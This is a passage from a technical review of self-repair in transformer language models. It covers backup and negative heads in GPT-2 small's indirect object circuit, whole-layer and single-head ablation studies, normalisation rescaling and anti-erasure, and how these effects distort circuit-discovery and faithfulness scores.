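Removing 9.6, the last Name Mover, raises the score by 0.20. The head still passes the minimality test because the test uses the absolute size of the change, so passing shows only that 9.6 affects the score, not that it helps. Among the backups, removing 11.2, the head that favoured "John" before the ablation, lowers the score most, by 0.42. These numbers depend on the order of removal, so they can't be used to rank the heads, but they do show that a head's behaviour in the intact model can be a poor guide to its behaviour in a damaged one.

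The remaining two backups, 9.0 and 11.9, barely qualify as members of the circuit. With the Name Movers and negative heads removed, removing either one lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop equal to about 1% of the intact model's logit difference. The circuit is therefore minimal by this measure, even though some of its heads have very little effect.

### The naive circuit

Wang and colleagues use the name "naive" for the smaller circuit mentioned earlier, which has half the heads but a better faithfulness score. A researcher who never ablated the Name Movers together might have published it. Its 13 heads are the three Name Movers, the four S-Inhibition Heads, two of the four Induction Heads, two of the three Duplicate Token Heads and the two Previous Token Heads. The 13 missing heads are the eight backups, the two negative heads, the other two Induction Heads and the third Duplicate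 Token Head.

Against the full reference, the naive circuit has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.5. The recall depends heavily on whether the reference includes the backup heads. Without them, the reference has 18 heads and recall rises to 0.72, though the circuit and the model are unchanged.

The negative heads are the obvious explanation for its small faithfulness gap, since the full circuit contains both and they push the answer down. The minimality table includes the necessary test, a run of the full circuit without 10.7 and 11.10:

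| Circuit | Heads | Recall | Logit difference | Gap from the model's 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 26 | 1.0 | 3.10 | 0.46 |
| Full without the negative heads | 24 | 0.92 | 4.07 | 0.51 |
| Naive | 13 | 0.5 | 3.46 or 3.66 | 0.1 |

(The paper reports the size of the naive circuit's gap but not its direction, hence the two values.)

Removing the two negative heads raises the logit difference by 0.97, or by 1.45 starting from the table's value of 2.62. Either increase is more than enough to explain why the naive circuit no longer falls 0.46 short of the model. But the negative heads can't be the only explanation, because leaving out just those two gives a logit difference of 4.07, which overshoots the model by 0.51. The other 11 omissions must together lower the logit difference by between 0.4 and 0.6 to produce the naive circuit's score.

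The naive circuit's excellent score is therefore largely the result of cancellation, like that of circuit {c} in the toy model. It lacks both heads that help and heads that hurt, and the two errors happen to be similar in size. The individual effects are also not additive. With the negative heads gone, ablating 5.9 alone causes a loss of 0.74 and ablating 5.8 alone causes a loss of 0.24, which together already exceed the loss to be explained. When Shi and colleagues removed edges from the IOI circuit step by step, faithfulness did not change steadily in one direction, and they too point to the negative heads.

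The negative heads also partly back each other up. From a starting score of 2.62, removing 11.10 adds 0.51 and removing 10.7 adds 0.65, but removing both adds 1.45, more than the sum. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains that both heads suppress names the model is already predicting, so if 10.7 has not suppressed "Mary", 11.10 has more to suppress. Omitting just one of them from a circuit would inflate its faithfulness score, but by less than omitting both.

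The completeness test does show that the naive circuit is incomplete. After random sets or whole classes of heads are ablated from both, the model keeps much more of its performance than the naive circuit does. The full circuit did well on these same tests. When the heads are chosen by greedy search, both circuits do about equally badly. Adding the backups and the other missing heads thus made the explanation robust to random and whole-class ablations, but it worsened the faithfulness score and still left a gap between the circuit and the model under greedy search.

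Training a model to rely on fewer components can remove backup heads from the circuit that automated discovery recovers. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) further trains a finished model so that one behaviour depends on fewer components. Before this training, automated discovery on GPT-2 small returned 61 heads, including 25 of the 26 in the published circuit, for a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.41. Afterwards it returned 24 heads, 17 of them in the published circuit, for a recall of 0.65 and a precision of 0.71. All three Name Movers remained, but three of the eight backups dropped out. Because the extra training changes the model, the published circuit is no longer a fair reference for scoring, and the lower recall doesn't necessarily mean that discovery got worse.

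### How the work changes hands

Wang and colleagues identified the backups but did not report how much of the repair they carry out as a group. Gong and colleagues measured this four years later. They zeroed the three Name Movers and recorded how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference, before and after:

| Source | Intact model | Name Movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
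| Three Name Movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Logit difference of the model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

(The heads don't sum exactly to the logit difference because MLPs and embeddings contribute too.)

The model loses a contribution of 2.52 to the logit difference, but the logit difference falls by only 0.28. The backups triple their contribution, which accounts for just under half of the heads' total gain. The rest comes from heads outside the Name Mover and backup groups, including the two negative heads. In an earlier experiment, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the same kind of repair to the negative heads. These heads subtract less from the logit difference once the Name Movers no longer predict "Mary", which raises it. A reference circuit that omitted the negative heads as irrelevant to the correct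 answer would therefore also omit a large part of the repair.

The backup heads are slightly active in the intact model. Together they contribute 0.57, an average of 0.07 per head, compared with 0.84 per Name Mover. They also attend to the indirect object about six times as much as other heads (0.19 against 0.03). Head 10.6 is typical, and its contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21.

The backup heads take over gradually. Gong and colleagues removed the three Name Movers one at a time and measured the average performance loss from then ablating a backup. The loss was 0.05 with all three present, 0.06 with one removed, 0.08 with two removed and 0.10 with all three removed. For randomly chosen heads, it stayed at or below 0.02.

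A larger contribution doesn't by itself prove that the backups are responsible for the recovery. To test this, Gong and colleagues ablated the Name Movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run, so that they could not respond. This is the same operation as freezing b in the toy model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, from 2.29 to about 1.72, which makes the total loss 0.85, or 33%. (That the backups also contribute 0.57 in the intact model is a coincidence.)

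Freezing the backups caused a loss of 0.57, less than the 1.11 they had gained, probably because other heads compensated in turn. For instance, the negative heads in layers 10 and 11 come after several of the backups, and their negative effect can weaken further when those backups write less. The 0.57 therefore measures what the model loses when the backups can't respond, and it probably understates how much they were contributing.

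Gong and colleagues' drop of 0.28 is 11% of the intact value, about twice the 5% that Wang and colleagues reported. Part of the difference comes from the intact model's lower score on Gong and colleagues' prompts, which is 2.57 compared with 3.56 on Wang and colleagues' prompts. A drop of 0.28 from 3.56 would be 8%. Gong and colleagues used a single sentence template, with 96 prompts in each of four samples, while Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, each with the names in either order.

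The ablations also differ. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which leaves the constant part of a head's output in place, while zeroing removes that too. Gong and colleagues also tried other replacement values and templates, but they report only how well their method then finds the backups, not how far the logit difference falls, so we can't tell how much the replacement value or the template matters. In a second experiment by Gong and colleagues that also scaled the Name Movers to zero, the logit difference fell from 2.58 to 2.36, or 9%, so the percentage drop varies by a couple of points even within one paper. On all these measurements, the model keeps around nine tenths of its performance or more.

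### A correct set of heads that fails a necessity test

The evidence that the Name Movers produce the answer in the intact model is about as good as such evidence gets. They attend to the right name, their weights copy names, and their direct contribution of 2.52 is nearly as large as the whole logit difference. Yet a test of necessity would reject them. Other ablations by Gong and colleagues show how misleading the size of the damage can be here:

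| Heads ablated | Fall in the logit difference (from 2.57) |
|---|---|
| Three Name Movers | 0.28 |
| Random heads chosen to cause similar damage | 0.30 |
| Eight backups | 0.30 |
| Four S-Inhibition Heads | 1.31 |
| Induction Heads | 1.34 |
| Name Movers and backups together | 1.30 |

Judged only by the damage from removing them, the Name Movers appear about as important as a set of random heads picked to match them. The eight backups appear slightly more important than the Name Movers, even though they contribute less than a quarter as much in the intact model. The S-Inhibition Heads, which only steer the Name Movers, appear more than four times as important as the Name Movers themselves. This is probably because the backups need steering too. A backup can replace a Name Mover, but if nothing marks "John" as the repeated name, the backup also lacks the signal for which name to copy.

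The failed test still shows that GPT-2 small can do the task without its Name Movers, which would matter a great deal to someone hoping to remove the behaviour by deleting them. But it doesn't show whether the model relies on them when they are present. Testing that requires stopping the other heads from reacting, as path patching does.

Ablating more heads together reveals more of their effect, but only up to a point. Ablating the Name Movers alone lowers the logit difference by 0.28, and ablating the backups alone lowers it by 0.30. Ablating both groups together lowers it by 1.30, more than twice the sum of the separate drops, but about half of the logit difference still remains with all 11 heads ablated. Shi and colleagues found that ablating the whole published circuit harmed the task more than ablating the complete model. Damage therefore doesn't always grow with the number of components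 removed, and a necessity test that assumes it does can give the wrong answer even when the circuit is right.

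## How much self-repair occurs, from whole layers to single heads

Self-repair among the Name Movers could have been a special case, since Wang and colleagues studied one small model on one kind of sentence. Two later studies looked for it elsewhere. McGrath and colleagues ablated entire layers of a much larger model as it recalled facts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text.

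### Ablating a whole attention layer

McGrath and colleagues used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. Their 1,209 prompts came from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation, such as Honus Wagner and the sport he played, and the model has to complete it with the answer, in this case baseball.

They tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token, after subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's predictions. They measured each layer's direct effect by applying the unembedding to its output, and its total effect by resample ablation, which replaces the layer's output with its output on another prompt. A single replacement gave noisy results, so they used replacements from 15 other prompts.

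The total effect alone doesn't reveal which layers compensate. To find them, McGrath and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Run the intact model and record the direct effect of every attention layer and MLP layer.
2. Ablate one layer, let the later layers recompute, and record all the direct effects again.
3. Subtract the first set from the second and add up the changes in the later layers.

The sum in step 3 is the compensation. Apart from any change in the final normalisation, it equals the gap between the direct and total effects. In the model's middle layers, the compensation made up for roughly 70% of the loss.

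The size of the repair depends on depth. Ablating an early layer has a large total effect but almost no direct effect, because early layers prepare information for later ones and write little of the answer themselves. At the very end of the model, only the direct effect matters, since few layers remain to respond. In between, direct effect and compensation rise and fall together. The relationship is tightest at layer 23, where a straight-line fit between the two explains 92% of the variance. The share of the loss restored is the slope of the line, not this percentage. The slope is below 1 at every layer after the 13th, so the repair there is incomplete on average.

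Few attention layers compensate when another is ablated. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 increased its contribution while the other attention layers hardly changed. The later MLP layers kept their usual pattern in a weaker form. Many of them normally push the leading answer down, and they did so less once the layer promoting it was gone. McGrath and colleagues call these single examples largely anecdotal, but their results over all the prompts include both kinds of response. Attention accounts for more of the compensation after early ablations, and by layer 23 almost all of it comes from the MLPs. The name "hydra effect" suggests new heads growing to replace a lost one, which describes layer 20's response better than the MLPs' weaker suppression.

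### Single heads on ordinary text

A whole attention layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of what a language model reads. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one head at a time on text from The Pile, the collection on which the open Pythia models were trained. They ran a million tokens through the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models, and fewer through others such as Llama-7B. They define self-repair as

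self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE.

Here Δlogit is the correct next token's logit after the ablation minus its logit before, and ΔDE is the same difference for the ablated head's direct effect. The replacement output comes from unrelated text, so the head's new direct effect is usually close to zero, which makes ΔDE close to minus the original direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda illustrate the formula with a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Without compensation, removing the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and later parts of the model have replaced 60% of the head's contribution. The first row of the table below shows this example, and the other rows use different numbers to show what the signs mean.

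| Case | Head's direct effect | Δlogit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial repair | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Overcorrection | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 |
| Breakage further on | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Partial repair of a head that opposes the answer | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 |

A negative value can therefore mean two things. In the third row, the head was helping, and later components that relied on it also got worse, so nothing was repaired. In the last row, the head was lowering the correct logit. Removing it should have raised that logit by 0.5, but later components compensated by cancelling most of the gain, even though this worked against the right answer.

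Rushing and Nanda's definition is slightly broader than the sum that McGrath and colleagues use, because it also counts the effect of the final normalisation. The difference matters for Pythia-1B, where each layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel. No head or MLP comes after the last layer's heads, yet the model still compensates for the loss of some of them.

Most heads contribute noticeably on only a small fraction of tokens, so an average over all text would mostly reflect tokens where the head does little. To compare models, Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. In every model family they tested, the model compensated for the loss of many individual heads in the later layers, by amounts that varied widely. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating such a head still left a small but noticeable loss. They also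 observe informally that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to trigger repair. Their measure is poorly suited to checking this, because it covers only what a head writes directly into the answer, and these heads work mainly through other heads.

### Variation and overcorrection

Rushing and Nanda found that ablating single heads gave no cleaner results than ablating whole layers, although they had expected it to, since removing a whole layer might be too drastic. For four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M, they compared the head's direct effect with the change in the logit when the head was ablated, on 5,000 separate tokens. Two of the heads show clear repair on average, but the amount varies widely from token to token. Head 14 of layer 20 has large direct effects on some tokens, but these hardly predict how much the logit changes when the head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda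 think the model may repair the loss of this head almost completely.

On some tokens the repair exceeds the original contribution, so the model predicts the correct token more strongly without a head that had supported it. Rushing and Nanda therefore do not give one overall repair rate. Dividing the repair by a direct effect near zero produces very large percentages, and a few of these can dominate an average. A rule such as "later layers repair 70% of the loss of any head" is false on their data, even if some heads come close.

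Overcorrection can also survive averaging. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, returned to the indirect object task with six Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model they ranked the heads that retrieve the name by their direct contribution and zeroed enough of the top ones to remove about 0.8 from the logit difference. (Where whole heads did not give the right amount, they scaled the last one down.) They then measured what was left on 2,000 new prompts. The share repaired follows from the other two columns:

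| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Change in the logit difference | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | +0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | +0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | +0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | −0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | −0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | −0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models do slightly better on average after losing heads that help them, while the three larger ones lose more than half of what those heads supplied. Part of the explanation is that heads which suppress the answer are stronger in the small models, so the score recovers more when they suppress it less. The evidence for this trend is limited to one task, one trained model per size and zero ablation. Size isn't the only influence, because the 7-billion-parameter model of McGrath and colleagues restored about 70% of the loss, more than twice the share in the Pythia model of nearly the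 same size. The two experiments also differ in the task, the kind of ablation, the size of the part removed and the score, so it is hard to say which difference is responsible.

The trend still matters for circuit research because much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small, which is smaller than any model in the table. Redundancy may distort scores more in GPT-2 small than in the large models people use in practice.

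### What this does to importance scores

Most discovery methods rank a component by some estimate of its total effect, and self-repair makes that estimate too small. Suppose a method keeps every head whose removal has an effect of at least 0.3. The head in Rushing and Nanda's illustration contributes 0.5, but removing it has an effect of only 0.2, so the method drops it while keeping a head that contributes 0.35 and has no substitute. If the reference circuit contains both heads, recall falls because the method missed the one that contributes more.

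These errors vary across components. McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important a component is, the more likely the model is to withstand its loss. They began their study to automate ablation with an algorithm similar to ACDC, and concluded that ranking components by total effect gives a distorted picture of the intact model. However, they noted that repair is incomplete, which leaves some signal for an algorithm to find.

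Rushing and Nanda give another reason not to worry too much about self-repair. To draw a circuit, a researcher only has to decide whether each component is in or out, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. If a head's effect is twenty times the cutoff, losing 70% of it still leaves six times the cutoff. This argument works for ordinary text and for heads well above the cutoff, but not for borderline heads. Rushing and Nanda also accept that on a narrow task, self-repair may fully make up for the lost effect or even exceed it. The indirect object task comes close to full repair, since removing all three Name Movers reduces performance only slightly.

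Averaging over prompts causes a different error. If an ablation lowers the logit by 1.0 on half the prompts and raises it by 0.8 on the other half, the mean change is −0.1 and the head looks irrelevant. Yet it may matter on every prompt, with too little repair in one half and too much in the other. Faithfulness computed from average logit differences has the same weakness, because a circuit that is too strong on some prompts can offset being too weak on others. Reporting the spread over prompts as well as the mean would expose both problems.

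Overcorrection can even make a helpful head look harmful. The top retrieval heads of Pythia-1B contribute directly to the task, but ablating them raises the logit difference by 0.23, so ablation alone would suggest that they harm it. An algorithm that removes any component whose ablation improves performance would discard these heads, and the output score would seem to confirm the decision.

But the direct effect misses any head that works only by influencing other heads, as the S-Inhibition Heads do. Reporting both measures helps when they disagree, because their difference shows how much the rest of the model amplified or offset the loss of the component.

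### Repair as a reaction to unnatural activations

All these measurements depend on interventions that never happen in normal use. Rushing and Nanda point out in their own work on self-repair that an ablation can leave the network with a combination of activations that no input would produce, and that training did not prepare the model to respond sensibly to it. They first assumed that repair was something like a purpose of the network, but came to suspect that many instances are side effects of pushing the model into an unfamiliar state.

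Resample ablation, which McGrath and colleagues prefer, is meant to reduce this risk by using natural values, but combining natural values can still produce an unnatural activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a disc. Suppose a model's activations are pairs of numbers that always lie within 1 of the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the origin, even though each number comes from an allowed point.

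Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures of this kind, which have no effect on later layers, from "pernicious" ones, which activate pathways that are inactive in normal operation. A backup component that does nothing until an ablation closely fits the second description. But their evidence doesn't settle whether self-repair is pernicious, because they demonstrate the departures in real models with three other methods of intervention, and their examples of hidden pathways are synthetic. Whether such a pathway is a problem also depends on whether the claim is about the intact model or the damaged one. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides a way to test detection methods by adding hidden pathways to a real model. These pathways have no effect on ordinary benchmark prompts, and researchers know which interventions activate them.

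Unnatural activations can also make damage look larger, which is the opposite of what repair does. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that a replacement value deletes information about the prompt and may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that harms the model's predictions least. On the indirect object task, this causes 33.0% of the loss that mean ablation causes for the median component, 17.7% of the loss under resample ablation and 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation. By their reasoning, most of the damage in an ordinary ablation comes from inserting false information rather than deleting real information. However, the constant that harms predictions least may also be the one that best triggers the model's backups, in which case the smaller loss would partly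 reflect more repair.

The size of the repair varies with the method. Rushing and Nanda zero-ablated a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, where only the final normalisation can respond, and found that this sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been contributing to it. They therefore advise against zero ablation and suggest freezing the normalisation or using path patching.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues support the same point with a gentler intervention. They rounded the weights of the retrieval heads to 4-bit precision, a common way to compress models, so that the heads kept running but worked less well. In Pythia-410M, the output fell by about 55% of the lost contribution, so about 45% was repaired. When they zeroed heads in the same model to remove a similar contribution of about 0.5, the repair was about 110%, more than twice as large. The comparison isn't exact, because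 the rounding may have affected more heads, including some that would otherwise have compensated.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain why one ablation can be much harsher than another. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. On their scale, 3 is a dose of +1, 1 is a dose of −1, and the midpoint, 2, is a dose of 0. Setting the neuron to zero then gives a dose of −2, well past the false statement's −1. If the two values were 2.2 and 1.8, setting the neuron to zero would give a dose of −10. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but not for every pair. Some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found could come from unequal doses, although these can't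 be calculated for text from The Pile, which has no matching opposite.

Ahmad and colleagues also have evidence against treating repair as *only* a reaction to strange values. They varied the neurons that carry the verdict between their two natural values and measured later parts of the network that these neurons could reach. Of 81 parts, 68 responded in proportion to the size of the change, and 52 of those opposed it. Lines fitted without the intermediate values predicted the responses at those values with a median error of 9% of each part's range. So compensation appears even without an extreme replacement value. However, the neurons still hold one statement's values while the rest of the network processes another statement, so the combination can be unnatural. The findings also rest mainly on one task and on parts they selected because their weights relate to words for truth and falsity.

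Another test is to compare the ablation with disturbances of the same size and position that are unrelated to what the ablated block computed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this in an image model. Compensation depended on the block's content rather than the size of the disturbance, which is hard to explain as a general response to being disturbed. A language model might behave differently, but the same control would be easy to add to the experiments on attention heads.

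Corrupting the input instead of the network offers a more natural comparison. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only transformers on clean number sequences and then corrupted some of the numbers. The models still continued many sequences correctly, and accuracy fell to 50% only when about 40% of the positions were corrupt. The models had not been trained to recover from errors, so robustness to damage can arise from ordinary training. Switching off all eight heads in a single layer also barely changed accuracy, averaged over the choice of layer, so recovery did not depend on one specialised group of heads. Garg and Beck regard this as related to self-repair but distinct from it. A model can often work out the answer from the uncorrupted numbers, which need not involve one component taking over from another.

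## The mechanisms that produce self-repair

Self-repair is the sum of several processes that push the score in the same direction. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues separated these processes in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, by tracking how each part's direct contribution changed after an ablation. They zeroed the ten heads that contribute most to retrieving the right name in the indirect object task, and the logit difference fell by 0.97 less than the contribution they had removed. Heads that normally suppress the answer supplied 0.32 of this by suppressing it less. All the remaining heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51. The other 0.14 came from the final normalisation, which does not count as a circuit component.

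A reference circuit is a list of components, so whether it can include the source of a repair depends on the mechanism. Some repairs come from one identifiable head, some from scattered neurons, and some from arithmetic that cannot be listed as a component.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Before the unembedding, a transformer divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. GPT-2 and Pythia do this with LayerNorm, and the Llama models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which has the same effect here. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and what remains in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

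Suppose the stream consists of two numbers, and only the first affects the right answer's logit. One head writes (3.5, 0) and all the other components together write (4.5, 6). The sum, (8, 6), has length 10. Let the logit be ten times the first number divided by the length. The intact model's logit is 10 × 8 / 10 = 8, of which the head supplies 3.5. Without the head, the stream is (4.5, 6), its length is 7.5, and the logit is 10 × 4.5 / 7.5 = 6. The logit falls by 2 instead of 3.5, so rescaling makes up for 43% of the loss, although no other component has changed its output.

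Rushing and Nanda derive the general formula for a head with no attention or MLP layer after it. If S is the divisor in the intact run and S′ the divisor after the ablation, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

In the example, S/S′ is 10/7.5, or 1.33. The first term, the boost to the existing logit, is +2.67. The second term, the head's lost contribution at the new scale, is −4.67, so the two add up to −2.

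Real divisors change far less than this, but they rescale the whole logit, which is often much larger than one head's contribution. With a ratio of only 1.02, a logit of 10 and a head that contributes 0.5, the formula gives 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so rescaling restores 38% of the loss.

The residual stream shrinks under ablation because the output of a head that strongly predicts the next token tends to point the same way as the outputs of other components that predict it. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The LayerNorm divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

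Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation repairs about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. For each token, they divided the repair due to normalisation by the head's direct effect, capped the result between 0 and 100%, and then averaged. They point out that, because of the cap, an average of 30% could also mean that rescaling exceeds the head's whole direct effect on 30% of tokens and does little on the rest. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head contributes 1.0 and the model restores 0.6, rescaling that restores 0.3 accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the repair.

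Normalisation explained less of the repair in other experiments. In GPT-2 XL, it accounted for 14% of the repair after ten heads were ablated. It never contributed more than 0.21 logits, and when more than about 140 heads were ablated, it slightly increased the damage. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in their true-or-false task. Instead of deleting a neuron's value, they replaced it with its value on the opposite statement, which doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream. The contribution of normalisation therefore depends heavily on the intervention.

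Rescaling multiplies all the logits by about the same factor. It can widen the gap between "Mary" and "John", but it can't change which name has the higher logit. Rescaling therefore affects a faithfulness score based on logit differences, but has almost no effect on one based on how often the correct name ranks higher.

This rescaling adds no component for a structural score to count. It applies the same division to every component's output, and no head or MLP takes over from the missing one. It can still distort which components a discovery method selects.

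### Neurons that stop erasing

The late MLP layers that McGrath and colleagues studied often lower the leading token's logit, and they lower it less when the attention layer promoting that token is ablated. Rushing and Nanda call this kind of repair *anti-erasure*. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response to the head's output. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though the head's direct effect was 1.0.

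By the definition of self-repair, the model has restored 0.7, even though no other component has taken over the head's function. This repair depends on the neuron reading the head's output. If the head and the neuron both responded to an earlier component and not to each other, the neuron's −0.7 would remain after the ablation and there would be no repair.

To find the neurons responsible, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where that layer repaired the most. On most of those tokens, the neuron that contributed most to the repair lowered the correct logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so its total contribution alone would have shown no sign of erasure.

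A few neurons account for much of the repair. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and on more than 40% of the tokens examined, a single neuron restored at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda report informally that the contributions of a handful of neurons often add up to nearly all of a layer's repair. That sum is a little misleading, because roughly 40% of the layer's neurons also change slightly, in both directions, and those changes largely cancel. In Llama-7B, only the top repairing neuron lowers the correct logit on average when the head is not ablated, so erasure doesn't fully explain the repair even for the most active neurons.

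The neurons that contribute most to the repair also vary from token to token. For the Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda chose not to give a single figure for how much of the loss these neurons offset, because small changes to the experiment could change it a lot.

Erasing neurons are active in the intact model, so they belong in any full account of how it arrives at its final logits, but they are hard to list. A circuit whose smallest unit is an MLP layer can include them only by including the whole layer, with thousands of neurons that have no part in the task. Listing individual neurons makes sense only for prompts similar enough that the same neurons recur. The published IOI circuit consists of attention heads alone, so finding erasing neurons does not change a method's structural score against it.

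### Copy suppression

Attention heads can also erase. McDougall and colleagues illustrate this with head 10.7 of GPT-2 small and the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict "love" because the word has already appeared. The head then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

Much of this is visible in the head's weights. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, when the stream predicts a given token, the weights direct the head's attention most strongly to that token. For 84.70%, attending to a token makes its logit one of the ten that fall the most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this mechanism, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. They measured this on ordinary web text, so copy suppression is the head's main function in general, not only on the indirect object task.

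In that task, the model is already predicting "Mary", which the Name Movers write into the stream. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the Name Movers' output in the input to heads 10.7 and 11.10, the extra attention these heads gave "Mary" over the other name fell to 0.08 for 10.7 and almost zero for 11.10. Because the heads attend less to "Mary", they suppress it less.

These two heads (L10H7 and L11H10) supplied the 39% of repair mentioned earlier. McDougall and colleagues computed this figure as a share of the total rise in the later attention heads' contributions after they ablated the Name Movers. It therefore leaves out the MLPs and the normalisation, and it doesn't measure how much of what the ablation removed was restored.

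This kind of repair has a natural limit. A head that subtracts 0.4 from the score can return 0.4 by falling silent, and it can return more only if it starts to support the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the suppressing heads subtract 0.41 from the logit difference in the intact model, and ablating ten retrieval heads frees 0.32 of it. The limit also explains much of why small Pythia models repair themselves better than large ones, as the measurements by Gupta and colleagues show:

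| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression in the intact model | 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |
| The same, as a share of the logit difference | 25% | 5% |
| Share of a 0.5-logit loss restored by weaker suppression | about 73% | just over 10% |
| Share of the remaining loss restored by other heads | about 80% | about 9% |

(The last row comes from a separate experiment with a loss of about 0.8 logits.)

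Negative heads should count as circuit members because they act on every normal run. If the reference circuit leaves them out because they oppose the correct answer, a method that correctly finds them gets a lower precision score.

### Backup heads

Backup heads also react to the Name Movers, but in the opposite way:

| | While the Name Movers predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | Once the Name Movers are gone |
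|---|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | attend to "Mary" more | lower its logit | attend less, so subtract less |
| Backup heads | attend to "Mary" less | raise its logit | attend more, so add more |

McDougall and colleagues inferred this contrast from the weights. They combined the output weights of the Name Movers with the attention weights of later heads and tested the result on 141 names. After a Name Mover copies a name, a negative head's weights make it attend more to that name, while a backup head's weights make it attend less.

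It is less clear what signal the backup heads read. Most of them hardly changed their contribution when McDougall and colleagues removed the obvious candidate, the part of the Name Movers' output that raises the logit of "Mary", from the backup heads' input. Something else in the Name Movers' output matters, but the researchers could not identify it.

In Pythia-410M, Gupta and colleagues blocked the retrieval heads' output from selected backup heads but left it available to every other component. The backup heads' contribution did not increase, although it had increased after an ordinary ablation. In this model, the backup heads therefore seem to respond to a missing head through intermediate components.

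Two of the eight published backup heads in GPT-2 small, 9.0 and 9.7, can't react to the Name Movers. They are in the same layer as Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9, and one layer before 10.0. All the heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them writes to it, so 9.0 and 9.7 produce the same output whether or not the Name Movers are working. Wang and colleagues may have listed them because their path patching let the MLPs recompute, so a head's measured effect could change even though its output did not.

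The net repair by backup heads can also understate how much they do. After Gupta and colleagues removed about 0.85 logits of retrieval from Pythia-12B, the other attention heads restored a net 0.07. Yet freezing the heads that had responded most increased the damage from 0.58 to 0.88. Some heads may respond in the wrong direction and cancel the others' gains, which could explain the small net repair, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this. In Pythia-12B, it took 34 heads to account for 90% of the positive response, compared with one in Pythia-1B. If large models do spread backup work over dozens of heads, a complete reference circuit for such a model would be much longer than the IOI circuit, and most of its entries would matter very little.

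Researchers disagree about whether backups belong in the reference. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) argue in *GIM* that a component should get no credit if it starts to contribute only after an ablation. Their analogy is that if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived the shooting in Sarajevo and later died of cancer, nobody would conclude that cancer helped to kill him in 1914.

The argument holds for explaining what produced a particular output, but a circuit that must also predict what the model does when damaged must include the backups. When Gong and colleagues added the heads they had recovered to an incomplete IOI circuit, its incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24. Listing backups as a separate class, as Wang and colleagues did, is sensible because it lets anyone compute recall with and without them. A method that aims to explain the intact model should not lose recall for missing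 a head that is nearly idle in that model.

### Softmax redundancy

Repair can also happen inside a single attention head. The head computes a score for each earlier position in the text. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values stored at those positions. Because softmax makes the weights add up to 1, reducing one increases the others.

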